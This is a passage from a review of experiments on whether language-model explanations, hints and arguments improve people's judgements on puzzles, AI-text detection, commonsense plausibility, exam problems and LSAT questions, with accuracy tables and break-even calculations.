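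The four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly. Students who read written explanations got about 57% right, 32 points more than those who worked alone. However, the groups did not all solve the same puzzles, because the researchers chose a set for each condition with six puzzles the AI got right and four it got wrong. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest benefit or harm from the explanations.

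An earlier experiment in the same paper had similar results. Twenty-seven students answered similar puzzles first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

### Explanations that don't state an answer

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which people judged whether short online posts came from a person or a language model. The researchers randomly assigned 1,277 participants to seven conditions. One group had no help and saw only the post. The others also saw a few hints from a language model about what to look for, such as "informal emotive language". Like ELABOR's elaborations, the hints were meant to guide readers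 without telling them the answer.

People who saw only the post were right 50.2% of the time (95% interval 47.6% to 52.8%), no better than guessing. With ordinary hints from the model Qwen 3.6, they were right 51.2% of the time. This small average gain again combines different effects on human-written and AI-written posts. The hints raised accuracy on human-written posts from 55.0% to about 60% or more. On AI-written posts, accuracy fell slightly from 45.4%, though that drop could be due to chance.

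This is probably because the ordinary hints mostly pointed to signs of human writing, regardless of who had written the post. Another language model classified fewer than 40% of the hints for AI-written posts as pointing towards an AI author.

Shu and colleagues then trained Qwen to write hints that lead people to the right judgement:

1. They collected 21,263 judgements from 2,452 people who had read posts with hints.
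2. They trained a small model to predict from a post and its hints how people would judge it.
3. They rewarded Qwen for hints that, according to this model, would make a correct judgement more likely.

With the new hints, people were right 63.8% of the time (62.2% to 65.3%) overall and 60.8% of the time on AI-written posts. When a language model supplied the judgements in the first step, the same method led to 55.2% accuracy. Training Qwen on people's preferences between hints did no better. In a second experiment, people guessed a US politician's party from a speech. They were right 50.7% of the time without hints, 51.2% with ordinary hints and 61.7% with hints from a specially trained model.

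The trained hints may have worked partly by revealing the model's verdict. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the hints pointed towards an AI author, and readers could follow them without learning how to recognise AI writing. A comparison group that saw only the verdict would have shown how much the hints contributed beyond it.

### Arguments about things people already know

Many people in these experiments didn't know the answer, which makes them different from experiments with commonsense questions. The closest study on commonsense questions is by Palta and colleagues. They took 50 questions from each of Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and used the gold answer and one randomly chosen wrong option for each question. GPT-4o wrote one argument for every option and one against it. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the gold answer is the bedroom.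 The argument for this answer is that a bedroom is private and comfortable, and the argument against it is that people in many households share bedrooms.

Raters saw one option at a time and judged its plausibility on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). For each option, five people saw the argument for it, five saw the argument against it, and five saw both, for a total of 3,000 new ratings. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those in the team's earlier study of the same questions, in which raters saw no arguments.

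| Argument shown | Social IQA, gold answers | Social IQA, wrong options | CommonsenseQA, gold answers | CommonsenseQA, wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the option | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against the option | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments in favour of an option made wrong options seem more plausible and gold answers less plausible. Averaged over both, they changed the ratings by only 0.1 points on Social IQA and not at all on CommonsenseQA.

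Palta and colleagues explain the drop for gold answers using the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that a speaker should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. When somebody argues at length that an obvious answer is "plausible", a reader may infer that it is only plausible and begin to doubt it. Language models given the same rating task rated the gold answers higher, on average, after reading arguments for them, so researchers who used models in place of human readers would have missed the drop.

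However, the drop is measured against earlier ratings, and people recruited at different times may use the scale differently. If the new raters were more reluctant to choose "very likely", the ratings of gold answers would have fallen the most. Comparisons among the new ratings are more reliable. Wrong options from Social IQA averaged 2.81 with an argument in favour and 1.85 with an argument against, so the arguments almost certainly influenced people.

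People's plausibility ratings can also change without changing their answers. Someone who lowers their rating of the gold answer from 5 to 4 will still choose it if the other options seem worse. With arguments in favour, gold answers on Social IQA still averaged 3.84, about one point more than the wrong options. But without arguments the gap was almost 1.8 points, so some people might well have switched answers on close questions.

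### Giving people more than one side

Since a one-sided explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, several teams have tried also giving readers reasons against the model's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people who had finished high school eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants judged whether a model's solution to each problem was correct, which was true half the time. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions and paid a bonus for correct judgements.

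| Shown with the problem | Accepted right solutions | Accepted wrong solutions | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Solution and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Solution and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Solution and a summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Solution and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

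Arguments in favour mostly made people accept more solutions, including wrong ones. With arguments on both sides, people accepted more right solutions and fewer wrong ones than with the solution alone. This is promising, but the groups were small. If we treat the roughly 200 judgements per group as independent, the 95% interval for the 6.6-point advantage is about −3 to +16 points. The full reasoning produced the same overall accuracy as the two-sided arguments. Readers found the one-sided arguments helpful in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for the two-sided ones.

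Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a similar idea with 192 people. Each person answered four two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then chatted with an OpenAI model from 2023 and answered again. The model's own answer was right on three of the four questions. Before the chat, a randomly chosen half also read the model's arguments for both options.

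Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments (95% interval 69% to 77%) and 69% without them (65% to 73%). The planned test found no significant benefit. In an exploratory analysis, people who read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, which helps when the model is wrong but lowers accuracy when it is right. When the model is right three quarters of the time, the two effects can largely cancel out.

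Cohen and colleagues found a much larger benefit with questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. They randomly assigned 80 science and engineering students to four groups of 20 and gave each student ten questions with answers from ChatGPT. They chose the questions so that ChatGPT was right on 60% of them. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right. The figure was 55.5% with explanations by human experts and 47.0% with the model's stated probabilities.

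The explanations helped students even when ChatGPT was wrong. Accuracy rose from 27.5% to 47.5% on the questions it got wrong, and from 62.5% to 89.2% on the questions it got right. The explanations may have helped on the first group because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to comment on each of the four options, so a student could notice that the comment on another option was more convincing than the comment on ChatGPT's choice.

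The 24-point difference is statistically clear for these questions, but its size is uncertain. The researchers did no power analysis beforehand, and ten questions is a very small sample. If workers and questions vary as much as the previous section assumed, the standard error would be about eight points and the 95% interval would run from roughly 8 to 40 points.

### Why the results differ

Experiments that report separate results for right and wrong answers allow a direct comparison of the effects of explanations in each case. Where both effects are positive, explanations help whatever the share of right answers, so there is no break-even share.

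| Experiment | Task | What the comparison group saw | Effect when the model supports the right answer | Effect when it supports a wrong one | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no links | Surprising facts | Model's answer | +11.0 | −4.6 | 29% |
| Kim and colleagues, with links | Surprising facts | Model's answer and links | +6.5 | −8.7 | 57% |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments for | Exam problems | Model's solution | +13.6 | −3.8 | 22% |
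| Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against | Exam problems | Model's solution | +7.3 | +7.3 | None |
| Cohen and colleagues | Law-school test | Model's answer | +26.7 | +20.0 | None |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude | Quiz | Question only | +12.2 | −15.1 | 55% |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek | Quiz | Question only | +8.3 | −17.5 | 68% |

The largest losses come from the two comparisons with people who had no help, partly because of what the comparison group sees. If that group also sees the model's wrong answer, the answer has already misled some of its members, so the measured loss includes only the further harm from the explanation. A break-even share of 29% therefore means that adding explanations to the answers is worthwhile if at least 29% of the answers are right, not that people should consult a model that is right 29% of the time.

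The task matters because it determines whether readers can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare each comment with the text. A reader who doesn't know the population of Brazil has to trust the model, unless the explanation contradicts itself or comes with a source. Readers could also check the visual puzzles by looking at them, but written descriptions of shapes and positions are hard to follow, which may be why the explanations added so little.

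How much the reader and the model each know also matters. When the model knows more, people tend to end up between their own accuracy and the model's. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people were right on 55% of the questions alone and 71% after the chat, while the model was right on 75%. They would have done slightly better by always accepting its answer. The students with the visual puzzles went from 24.6% alone to about 57% with explanations from an AI that was right on 60%.

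The students who answered LSAT questions with the model's explanations are the exception, since they scored 72.5%, well above the model's 60%. But the researchers deliberately included questions that the model got wrong. On a random selection of questions, the model would presumably have scored higher, and the students would have had fewer mistakes to correct.

People can also beat the model when they know answers that it gets wrong. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a model together had outperformed either alone. On factual questions, people did worse when they had longer conversations with the model. The researchers suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This works only while people know some answers that the model gets wrong, and such cases become rarer as models improve.

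The ceiling effect raises the break-even share on easy commonsense questions. Suppose people are right 93% of the time alone, and right explanations correct half of their mistakes, raising accuracy by 3.5 points. If wrong explanations lower accuracy by 15 points, as Claude's arguments did in the quiz, the break-even share is 15/18.5, or 81%. A model that is right on 95% of the questions would then raise accuracy by an average of 0.95 × 3.5 − 0.05 × 15, or about 2.6 points.
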